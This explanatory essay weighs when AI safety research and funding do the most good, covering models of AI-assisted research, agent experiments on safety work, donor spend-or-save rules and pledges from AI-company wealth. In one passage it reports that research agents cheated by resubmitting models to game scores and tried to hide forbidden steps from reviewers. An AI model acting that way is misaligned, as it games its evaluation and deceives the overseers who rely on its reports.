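| 100,000 | 49% | 29% | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | 21% | 7% | 2% |

If the work divides perfectly, 10,000 AI researchers working at human speed could do one person's year of work in 53 minutes. Some people understandably conclude from this that most of the safety research that matters will happen shortly before very powerful AI arrives, and that most of today's is marginal.

That conclusion assumes the AI research arrives in time. Suppose AI systems have a 50% chance of doing a million researcher-years of work before the deadline and a 50% chance of doing nothing useful. With logarithmic returns, one more human year keeps 51% of its value, almost all of it from the case where AI systems do nothing useful. In the additive model, the share of its value that human research keeps is never smaller than the probability that AI help comes too late.

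AI systems could easily become useful for safety research too late. AI agents improve fastest at tasks with a clear measure of success, and research on making AI more capable has more such tasks than safety research does. So agents may speed up the development of dangerous systems before they can help much with making those systems safe. Even if AI systems could do safety research, people may not trust them enough to rely on the results.

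### If human research multiplies AI research

In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the AI systems' work, much as a professor supervises graduate students. The better people understand the problem, the more useful research they get from the systems. The post suggests that understanding gained today could be worth ten times as much in research output later, though that figure is only illustrative.

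Suppose people can recognise and use only 10% of the research AI systems produce, because the rest is wrong or impossible to check. Twenty people spend a year building a better test, which raises the share to 11%. The table compares this with twenty person-years of ordinary research. The comparison uses logarithmic returns and the same 20,700 years of human research, with the value of ordinary research set to 1 when AI systems do no research.

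| Researcher-years done by AI systems | Twenty person-years of ordinary research | Twenty person-years on the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 0.67 | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.17 | 82 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.02 | 97 |

The value of ordinary research keeps falling as AI systems do more of the work. The value of the test rises and then levels off, because with logarithmic returns a 10% increase in usable research adds the same progress whatever the total. The size of the gap between the two values depends on the guess that the test raises the usable share by one percentage point. If it raised the share by only a tenth of a point, its value would be about a tenth as large, but still far more than that of ordinary research once AI systems do most of the work.

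A reply to the post questions which human contribution has the multiplying effect. It argues that people's skill as supervisors won't hold AI research back for long, and that the main obstacle will be deploying more powerful systems safely. On this view, it's better to work on scalable oversight, meaning ways to check systems that people can't easily check unaided, than to become an expert on one's favourite problem. Better oversight also helps everyone who uses AI systems for research, whatever problem they study.

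The post's author objects that nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe well enough to know whether better oversight has made a system safe to use, and that finding out would take the kind of basic science the reply puts second. The answer is that a company can compare two plans by how much each worries its safety team. That would let the company act, but the team may be worrying about the wrong things, so oversight research probably needs some basic science too.

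### Studying the finished system

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives another reason to expect faster progress later. Until advanced AI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors, so Bostrom expects moderate progress. Once it exists, they can experiment on the system itself and use it to help with the research. He expects very fast progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then several years at roughly the earlier moderate pace. After that, he expects very slow progress because the tractable problems will have run out. This pattern is an assumption in his model, which he supports with general arguments rather than measurements.

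Earlier research keeps much of its value even if the early burst, which he calls a "safety windfall", is large. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 50%, five years of early research cut it by a tenth each year, and a six-month pause to study the finished system halves the remaining risk. The research lowers the risk to about 30%, and the pause lowers it to 15%. Without the early research, the pause would have left the risk at 25%. Early research removes 10 percentage points of risk if there is a pause, and about 20 if competition prevents one.

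Early research can also shorten the pause people need, which might make them more willing to accept one. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a simpler case in which each year of delay halves the risk. The best delay is 2.6 years if the risk starts at 20%, and less than seven months if it starts at 5%. These figures are based only on the interests of people alive today. Including future generations would probably make the best delay longer.

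### Safety research with a clear score

By 2026, AI agents could do some safety research well. Wen and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on training a strong model with supervision from a weak one. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000.

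The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because the researchers were tuning known methods and had fewer working hours. The agents' results also didn't transfer reliably. Of two methods that Wen and colleagues tried on new datasets, one worked for both mathematics and coding, while the other failed on coding. When they tried one of the best methods on a larger Anthropic model with the company's training systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise, though they suspect they applied the method badly.

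Chen and colleagues tested agents on a wider range of problems. They chose ten ways in which AI models misbehave, such as deceiving users, flattering them or complying with disguised harmful requests. For each, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods and testing them on a small model. The researchers measured success on three to five benchmarks and rejected any method that clearly made the model less capable. The best methods closed part of the gap to a perfect score, ranging from 26% for flattery to 96% for exploiting flaws in a stated goal. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

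For seven of the ten problems, the researchers also collected ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, and the agents overtook that idea after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison between people and agents, because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. In Anthropic's summary of the deception result, agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. That seems to compare the agents' best methods with the average human idea, though the best human idea closed at least half of the gap. Still, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 in model use, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

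This experiment also offers some evidence about the multiplicative model. Chen and colleagues gave agents a human idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. In the earlier weak-to-strong experiment, giving each agent a different direction helped a lot, because agents without one soon converged on the same few approaches. So human guidance may help some agents on some problems, but it isn't a dependable multiplier.

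Earlier human research may matter more. When the agents worked on flattery, they closed 29.4% of the gap with a literature survey first and 20.7% without one, though this compares only one run of each kind. Of the methods they proposed for making models less power-seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which descends from the 2017 work on human preferences. The agents also relied on benchmarks that people had built and checked. They needed several good ones, because agents that worked towards a single benchmark found methods that failed to generalise.

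### Research without a clear score

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had to judge for itself what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data no longer resemble what a model was trained on. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use and access to powerful computers. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then reviewed the results as they would conference submissions.

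The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, fixed faults in rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

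The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the flaws that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than redesigning the research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might eventually help train better research agents, but they can't yet tell whether the reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper, since both papers were bad.

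Two papers are a small sample. The human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures, so it is less likely that the original software caused them. The result may not hold for long, because newer models could do better. The researchers plan to test some of them. Nine of the eleven people they surveyed beforehand wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

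### What OpenAI reports

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The definition matches the results of both sets of experiments, in which the agents did well when someone else had defined the task.

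The company also reports that it gives its agents 3.1 workdays of work for each human workday. If safety researchers did the same, and an agent's workday were as valuable as a person's, the field would effectively be 4.1 times as large. At η = 0.7, the marginal return would then fall to 37% of its old level. But eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work the company delegates, not how many researchers the agents could replace. People still decide what to do, so the actual fall would probably be smaller.

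### Work that keeps its value

Good tests and benchmarks are among the safest things to work on now. Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can work towards without gaming them. Suppose again that AI systems may do a million researcher-years of work, and that a better test would raise the usable share of it from 10% to 11%. If the AI work doesn't arrive in time, the test is useless. Building the test is still better than ordinary research if the chance that the work arrives in time is above about 1%. If the test raises the share to only 10.1%, that chance has to be above 11%.

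Tests can lose their value too. Chen and colleagues note that researchers have to adapt benchmarks as models improve and the tasks become too easy. AI systems may also learn to build tests themselves. Suppose they would do the million researcher-years of work over two years, and would have built an equally good test after one month. The human-built test is then worth about 3 in the units of the table above, not 82. That is still more than ordinary research is worth, but the drop is a reason to work on problems for which AI systems can't easily produce a test that people would trust.

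Some of those problems don't have a score yet, and turning a vague worry into something people can measure is a form of course setting. Another reply to *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* recommends working now on problems that a few years of effort could make easy for AI systems to speed up. For example, agents could make quick progress on the weak-to-strong problem in 2026 because people had already defined it and decided how to score it.

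Oversight research also does well under both models. It is itself safety research, and people need it before they can rely on AI systems to do the rest. Chen and colleagues caught AI agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance, and in some it tried to hide a forbidden step from the reviewer. These agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. On problems where flawed human judgement is the only check, a more determined system could produce convincing but wrong research on how to make its successors safe.

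Training people to judge research is useful even if AI help never arrives, because they can do the research themselves. If it does arrive, they can notice when an agent has drawn a large conclusion from a few small experiments, as the human reviewers did after months of work on the same questions. One commenter on the 2025 post found AI models useful only for questions he could almost answer already, because he could then spot the wrong answers.

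AI systems can help draft a law, but they can't bring an election forward or give a new regulator ten years of experience, so early policy work keeps much of its value even if research becomes much easier. General influence and trust should last longer than the details of a bill written for today's models. Ord advises avoiding plans that depend too closely on the present world. That advice matters most in policy work, because the politicians and leading companies may all have changed by 2035.

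Safety research that agents already do well, such as tuning training methods to improve a model's score on an existing benchmark, is the most likely to lose its value. A researcher might still do it because the model is about to reach millions of users, or to learn how to supervise agents that do the same work. But if the aim is to add to what people know by 2030, an agent can probably do it later for a few dollars an hour.

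## Should funders spend now or save?

A donor who invests their money for a few years can give more later. But by then, other people will have funded much of the best work, and advanced AI may already have arrived.

### A rule for a small donor

Suppose a donor is too small for their own gifts to affect the marginal return. The field's yearly spending grows at a rate G, the donor's investments grow at a rate r, and each extra year of saving carries a chance d that the money comes too late. Waiting a year multiplies the donor's money by 1 + r and its chance of being in time by 1 − d, but it divides the marginal return by (1 + G)^η. Waiting is therefore worth it if:

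(1 + r) × (1 − d) > (1 + G)^η

When the rates are fairly low, this is close to a rule that is easier to remember:

r > η × G + d

Suppose the field's spending grows by 50% a year, η is 0.7, and saved money has a 10% chance each year of coming too late. By the short rule, saving does more good than giving now only if the donor's investments grow by more than 45% a year (48% by the exact formula). If they grow by 20%, a dollar saved for one year does 81% as much good as a dollar given today, and a dollar saved for five years does 36% as much. If they grow by 60%, a dollar saved for five years does 50% more good than a dollar given today.

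The table gives the yearly investment growth that a saver needs, still with a 10% chance each year of being too late.

| Growth in the field's spending per year | η = 0.4 | η = 0.7 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 26% | 33% |
| 50% | 31% | 48% | 67% |
| 100% | 47% | 81% | 122% |

Few investors earn even 20% a year for long, so a small donor to a growing field should usually give now. The main exception is a donor with good reason to expect extraordinary investment returns.

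If the deadline has the same chance of arriving every year and the field grows steadily, the rule works whether returns fall because of crowding or because the easy problems run out. With a known deadline and no crowding, the timing of research doesn't matter, so any investment growth makes saving worthwhile, as long as organisations can use the money in time.

The chance d should include anything else that might stop the money from doing good, such as the donor losing interest. Adding 5 percentage points for that raises the growth needed in the first example from 48% to 56%.

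### One funder with all the money

A funder that provides much of a field's money can't treat the marginal return as fixed, because its own grants lower it. Cook and Corlouer's 2022 model considers the extreme case, in which a single funder controls all the money set aside for making artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level AI, go well. Each year the funder spends some of the money on research (x_R) and some on influence over AI development (x_I), which includes personal connections and policy, and it invests the rest.

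The model follows the funder's stocks of money (M), research (R) and influence (I). With Cook and Corlouer's guesses filled in, they change at these yearly rates:

dM/dt = r × M − x_R − x_I

dR/dt = x_R^0.3 × R^a − 0.03 × R

dI/dt = c × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I

The funder starts with $4 billion, which grows by 20% a year at first and later by 8.5%. Research loses about 3% of its value each year as it goes out of date. Influence fades much faster, with a half-life of 2.8 years, because the companies the funder influences may fall behind. The term c represents competition for influence. They guess that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and will eventually buy only 2% as much. The exponent a, which they set to 0, determines whether past research makes new research cheaper or more expensive.

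The exponents, 0.3 for research and 0.2 for influence, have the largest effect on how the funder should spread its spending over time. Doubling a year's spending on research produces 23% more research, and doubling the spending on influence produces 15% more influence. Cook and Corlouer write these exponents as η, but they are parallelisation exponents (λ). With these exponents, the marginal return to a year's spending falls with a steepness of 0.7 for research and 0.8 for influence, which makes spending in bursts very wasteful. Ignoring interest and lost value, $1 billion spread evenly over ten years buys five times as much research as $1 billion spent in one.

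Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness, S:

S = (γ × R^ρ + (1 − γ) × I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here γ is the importance of research relative to influence, and ρ is how easily one can replace the other. At ρ = 1, a funder could manage with research alone. If ρ is far below zero, whichever the funder has less of limits what it can achieve. Cook and Corlouer set ρ to 0.3 because they see the problem as mainly technical but think nobody can solve it in practice without influencing AI developers.

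The chance that things go well if AGI arrives at time t is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

Q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀)))

The chance is 50% when preparedness reaches S₀, and l sets how steep the curve is around that point. The funder chooses its spending to maximise the chance of success averaged over all possible arrival dates:

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

Here p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives at time t. The last factor is a 2% annual discount for other catastrophes and anything else that would make the work useless.

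Cook and Corlouer solved the model for three AI timelines and three levels of difficulty. If AGI had arrived in 2022, the modelled chance of success would have been 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. The table shows the average share of its capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. Two cells are ranges because the figures in their text differ slightly from place to place.

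| Median date for AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6–8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–9% |

Funders were spending at most 3% a year at the time. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule raised the chance of success by 39% in relative terms in the medium-difficulty case with a median of 2030, but by less than 2% in the hard case with a median of 2050.

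A later version draws nearly all the inputs at random from ranges, so readers don't need to know which cell of the table applies. The best constant spending rate in this version was 4% to 6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. Cook warns that it used few samples. The results still support spending more than 3%, but far less than the 35% at the top of the earlier range.

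### What the model leaves out

The best spending rate rose both when research got cheaper as it accumulated (a = 0.5) and when it got more expensive (a = −0.5). The first result makes sense, because early research then helps everything that follows. The second is odd, and Cook and Corlouer left it for later work to explain. A possible reason is that money saved for later buys less if each further step costs more. They describe the first case as highly parallel research and the second as highly serial, but a doesn't measure serial depth, because even in the "serial" case a funder with unlimited money could finish the research in a week.

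They consider the model's biggest weakness, especially for people with long timelines, to be its assumption that all research comes from the funder's own spending. That's a fair approximation if outsiders do very little research, but if they do a great deal, it hardly matters when the funder spends. Most of the growth in safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences has come from people with no visible link to safety organisations, so the omission could be serious.

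The model also keeps the return parameters constant. Cook and Corlouer point out that funders in 2022 had few people to assess grants and few projects that could grow, and that funders could improve both by starting new projects. A model with fixed exponents can't account for this benefit of early grants.

Users of the model have to set about 40 inputs, and Cook says he thought about each of his own for "at least five minutes", sometimes no longer. He based the money's growth rate on an estimate that donors linked to effective altruism had $32.3 billion, including $17 billion held by Sam Bankman-Fried. That input went wrong within weeks of the model's publication in October 2022, when Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed. His share would have done more good if it had been spent earlier on legitimate grants, but much of that money did not belong to him.

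Cook and Corlouer cite an opposing view from Michael Dickens, who in 2020 stressed the case for investing now and giving more later because he thought the discount rate was low. The discount rate is the yearly allowance for money becoming useless or less valuable. In the simplest model, where a single funder has logarithmic returns to each year's spending, the best share of capital to spend each year equals the discount rate, whatever the investments earn. Raising the discount rate from 1% to 10% raises the best yearly spending from 1% of capital to 10%. Much of the disagreement between patient and impatient donors may therefore come from how soon they expect advanced AI.

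### MacAskill's case for saving

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, argued in its July 2026 podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* that even people who expect advanced AI soon should save most of their money. He thinks donors should do most of their giving during an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely fast AI progress that might begin once AI systems do most AI research.

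He expects investments to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times, because the market doesn't seem to have priced in what AI will do. He also thinks money will still be useful after AGI. If AI systems can fully replace human workers, organisations will no longer have to spend years hiring people before they can use a large grant. Donors could then pay for huge amounts of research on defences against biological weapons, information security, interpretability, and neglected areas of philosophy such as population ethics. He also expects a period when prices have changed but large institutions haven't adapted, so faster donors can find bargains.

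Forethought's summary of the conversation also lists several things that could undermine the case. New donors might fund everything worthwhile first, and a richer world might offer fewer good opportunities. Too much spending could attract people who only want the money. Donors' values might change while they wait, so MacAskill discusses handing the money irrevocably to independent foundations whose rules the donor can't change.

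Forethought's *William MacAskill* page listed no essay by him on this question in late November 2026, so his figures come from the podcast and from people who saw a draft. One of those people, Carol N, wrote a reply, *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026), for Manifund, which runs a platform for funding charitable projects. According to the reply, MacAskill estimates in the draft that a large donor might want to give away about 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N proposes 30% to 50%.

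For a donor with $1 billion, MacAskill's figure means giving $50 million and Manifund's means giving $300 million to $500 million. If the donor spreads the giving evenly from August 2026, and we ignore investment growth, that is about 1.5% of the fund a year under MacAskill's figure and 9% to 15% under Manifund's. MacAskill would therefore have a large donor spend more slowly than the 3% a year that Cook and Corlouer thought too low, while Manifund's proposal is well within their range.

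### Investment returns and other people's giving

The reply accepts that AI investments could do extremely well. Its main objection is that many future donors own such investments too. They hold shares in Anthropic or OpenAI that they can't easily sell yet, and their giving will grow with the value of those shares.

Carol N gives an example in which a donor can either give $1 billion now, providing half of the year's funding, or wait for the money to grow tenfold. By then, another $100 billion a year that is not yet available will also have grown tenfold, so the donor's $10 billion would join $1 trillion a year of other giving. On the simple assumption that impact is proportional to the donor's share of total funding, the donor should give now.

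That assumption is close to logarithmic returns, and the answer can change if returns fall more slowly. Suppose a donor has $1 billion and other donors give $1 billion now. Money the donor saves grows tenfold in four years, but each year there is a 10% chance that it will come too late. The marginal return depends on how much everyone gives at the time. The table shows the share the donor should give now.

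| Other donors' giving in four years | η = 0.4 | η = 0.7 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 0% | 1% | 51% |
| $10 billion | 0% | 21% | 81% |
| $20 billion | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| $1 trillion | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At η = 0.7, the best share to give now is 5% if other donors' giving grows about sixfold, and 30% to 50% if it grows 12-fold to 17-fold. So a fairly small disagreement about how much others will give could explain the difference between MacAskill's and Manifund's figures, even if they agreed about everything else. Neither side used this model, and its inputs are guesses.

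A small donor facing the same numbers should either save all their money or give it all now. At η = 0.7, they should save if others' giving grows less than 15-fold and give if it grows more. MacAskill nevertheless thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. A plausible reason is that someone with $10,000 can give it all to the best project they know, while someone with $10 billion would soon run out of projects that good.

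The average return on an investment also exaggerates how much saving helps, because AI shares are worth most when many other donors are rich and another dollar does the least good. Suppose AI shares have equal chances of rising 20-fold and of losing half their value, an average of about tenfold growth. If other donors' giving rises and falls with the shares, then at η = 0.7 a saved dollar does 2.5 times as much good as a dollar given today if the shares rise, and 0.8 times as much if they fall. The average is 1.6, before allowing for the chance of being too late. At η = 1, saving gains nothing in either case.

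Someone who doubts that the market has mispriced AI has even less reason to wait. With ordinary returns of 8.5% a year, a dollar grows by only 39% in four years. In the same example, a small donor with an η of 0.7 should therefore give now unless others' giving will shrink.

### What late money can buy

Whether AGI is a deadline for giving depends partly on what a donor is trying to do. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, finds MacAskill's position "bonkers". In a passage quoted by a commenter on the Manifund reply, he argues that money given late will do little, because if things go badly, people will already be dead or have lost control, and if they go well, funding will be abundant and "the points of highest leverage will be gone".

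Carol N traces this disagreement to their values. MacAskill thinks that if humanity survives, the future could still be anything from mediocre to extremely good, and that steering it towards the best outcomes is worth more than preventing extinction. A funder who agrees has much more to fund after AGI arrives than one who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe.

How much value money keeps after AGI can make a large difference to the small donor's rule. Suppose AGI has a 15% chance of arriving each year, and the field's spending grows by 50% a year with an η of 0.7. If money is useless after AGI, investments have to grow by 56% a year to make saving worthwhile. If money keeps two-thirds of its value, the expected yearly loss falls from 15% to 5%, and investments have to grow by 40% a year.

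Manifund also objects to paying AI systems to do the work, and even to run a donor's foundation, because people who wait until AI is far more capable and then give it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment may be handing over control. This is a good objection for alignment funding, since a donor can safely delegate the whole problem only to a system that people already have reason to trust, and by then researchers must have solved much of it. The objection is weaker for research on biological defences, where people can test the results themselves, and for less capable AI systems that people can still supervise.

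The two sides also disagree widely about how much donors can usefully spend today. The reply quotes MacAskill's estimate of current opportunities as "maybe on the order of like hundreds of millions per year". It counters that Americans will spend $20 billion on the 2026 elections alone, and that wise leaders would be extremely valuable during an intelligence explosion. It also suggests giving $100 million to Manifund's own programme, in which selected individuals choose the grants.

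These examples show that donors could spend the money quickly, but not that the last million would do much good. A field that already gets $20 billion seems unlikely to offer easy gains unless a donor has found a neglected race or issue. The suggestion about Manifund's programme is at least partly a joke, but Manifund has an obvious interest in donors giving sooner.

### Early grants and later capacity

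The two sides are closest on grants that make later giving more effective. In the podcast, MacAskill says spending that will let a donor give more, faster and more effectively at the crucial time is different from ordinary donations, and he thinks such spending will often look best of all. Manifund agrees but argues that most ordinary donations also improve later giving. A grant to a new organisation pays for its current work and gives it time to find out what works, build trust among its staff and become credible to outsiders. The funder also learns which grants succeed.

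Part of the gap between 5% and 30% may therefore come from how each side counts the same grant. But preparing for later giving could take a lot of early money. Suppose an organisation can at most double its spending each year without its work getting worse. If it starts with $5 million in 2026, it can spend $40 million in 2029. A donor who wants to spend $4 billion well in 2029 needs 100 organisations like this to start in 2026, at a cost of $500 million in the first year. If they start in 2028, the donor needs 400. The doubling limit is a guess, and if AI systems can replace staff, organisations may grow much faster.

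MacAskill also worries that his whole argument might fail if giving well on a large scale depends on learning from real-world experience in a fixed order, because no amount of AI labour could shorten that process. For example, a foundation can't find out in a week whether a five-year grant worked. Manifund similarly doubts that going quickly from small grants to huge ones works well. It mentions MacKenzie Scott, who has given away billions of dollars in a few years, but doesn't show that her grants did worse than those made more slowly.

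Some projects take a long time whatever their budget. A commenter on the reply cites growing crops under simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories. He wants these finished well before AGI arrives, because he expects the risk of nuclear war and pandemics to be much higher around that time.

MacAskill's earlier paper, *When should an effective altruist donate?*, makes a related argument for giving early. The Global Priorities Institute's summary of the paper describes donations that help a movement grow as a kind of investment whose returns might be exceptional and might compound. A grant to a training programme is a better way to save than AI shares if it eventually brings in more money and work than the shares would.

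### How much money is coming?

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The estimated value of this and other giving from AI companies has risen quickly.

| Date of estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | $37.8 billion | Anthropic founders' pledges, with the company valued at $380 billion |
| May 2026 | At least $37 billion a year | Intended giving arising from the leading US AI companies |
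| November 2026 | $112 billion | Anthropic founders' pledges at the price when its shares began trading |
| After trading began | $156 billion | Anthropic's own fund, employees' pledges and the company's matching donations |

The first figure comes from Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe calculated the second. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports it along with the $112 billion, which is based on Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation at its initial public offering. The $156 billion is TechCrunch's estimate, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. It consists of about $80 billion in the company's fund, $23 billion from employees and $53 billion in matching donations. The estimate doesn't list the founders separately,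 and some of their shares could be in both totals, so adding the totals may count the same money twice.

Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* puts the combined assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors at perhaps $400 billion. Donors might spend around 10% of this a year, or $40 billion, which is close to Ransohoff's figure. Both the total and the rate are highly uncertain, but if the $400 billion is right, even MacAskill's 5% would be $20 billion by the end of 2029, or about $6 billion a year. That is many times the hundreds of millions a year he thinks donors can use well now. Manifund's 30% to 50% would be $35 billion to $59 billion a year. Percentages that seem reasonable for one donor may be far too high for all of them together, at least if the money has to go to AI safety.

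Most of the money from Anthropic's fund and its employees probably won't go to AI safety research. The fund's first commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers. Employees can choose their own causes, and charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope to benefit. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of the employees' money would go to AI safety and to groups linked to effective altruism, but nobody knows the proportions.

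The money may also arrive late or not at all. KSL reports that many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will first move them into donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors can recommend grants years later. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, expects AI donors to act with unusual urgency but notes that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes.

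The founders could also revoke their pledges, which are voluntary, and the amount they give depends on the share price (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). If the price halves, the $112 billion becomes $56 billion. Anthropic's fund is even more sensitive to price increases, because it may receive another 2% of the company each time the valuation rises by more than 50%. A charity that hires based on these figures could end up like the laboratories that expanded while the NIH budget was doubling.

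### Giving before the money arrives

In December 2025, Jeff Kaufman, who directs a team at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, concluded that if a lot of money is about to reach the charities you support, your own dollars are worth more before it arrives. Transformer reports that he expected to follow this reasoning in his own giving.

Kaufman's argument applies the small donor's rule to a sudden jump in funding rather than steady growth. Suppose AI safety receives $500 million a year in donations, then gets 10% of an extra $37 billion a year. Its funding grows more than eightfold, and at η = 0.7 a dollar given after the jump does 23% as much good as one given before. If AI safety gets only 2% of the new money, the later dollar does 53% as much good. Investing that dollar for a year at 20% would raise this to 64%, so giving before the jump is still clearly better. The $500 million and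 the 10% and 2% shares are guesses.

The advantage of giving now is smaller if charities plan ahead. A charity confident of getting money next year can spend its reserves now and refill them later, so an extra donation today changes less. The advantage is larger if the charity can't take that risk, or if hiring someone now would give it an experienced manager by the time the big grants come. A donor following Kaufman's advice should therefore look for organisations that are short of money this year and would use it to prepare.

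The wave of donations has taken longer to arrive than people expected in late 2025. Most employees' shares are locked up until spring 2027, so donors who read Kaufman's argument when he made it have had more than a year to act on it. If many of them do, they will use up some of the best opportunities, and giving early will have less of an advantage over giving late.

Coefficient Giving is speeding up for similar reasons. In July 2026, it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion and said it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". According to KSL, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said later that month that Coefficient Giving could become much larger, partly because it wanted to give money away faster as AI fortunes grew. He didn't expect it to dominate and saw plenty of room for other funders.

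The GiveWell commitment is for global health, where returns probably fall slowly, so it doesn't show how much faster Coefficient Giving should spend on AI safety. Coefficient Giving's shortage of grantmakers also limits how quickly it can spend there. But the grantmakers and organisations it adds in 2026 will have some experience when the new donors start looking for projects to fund.
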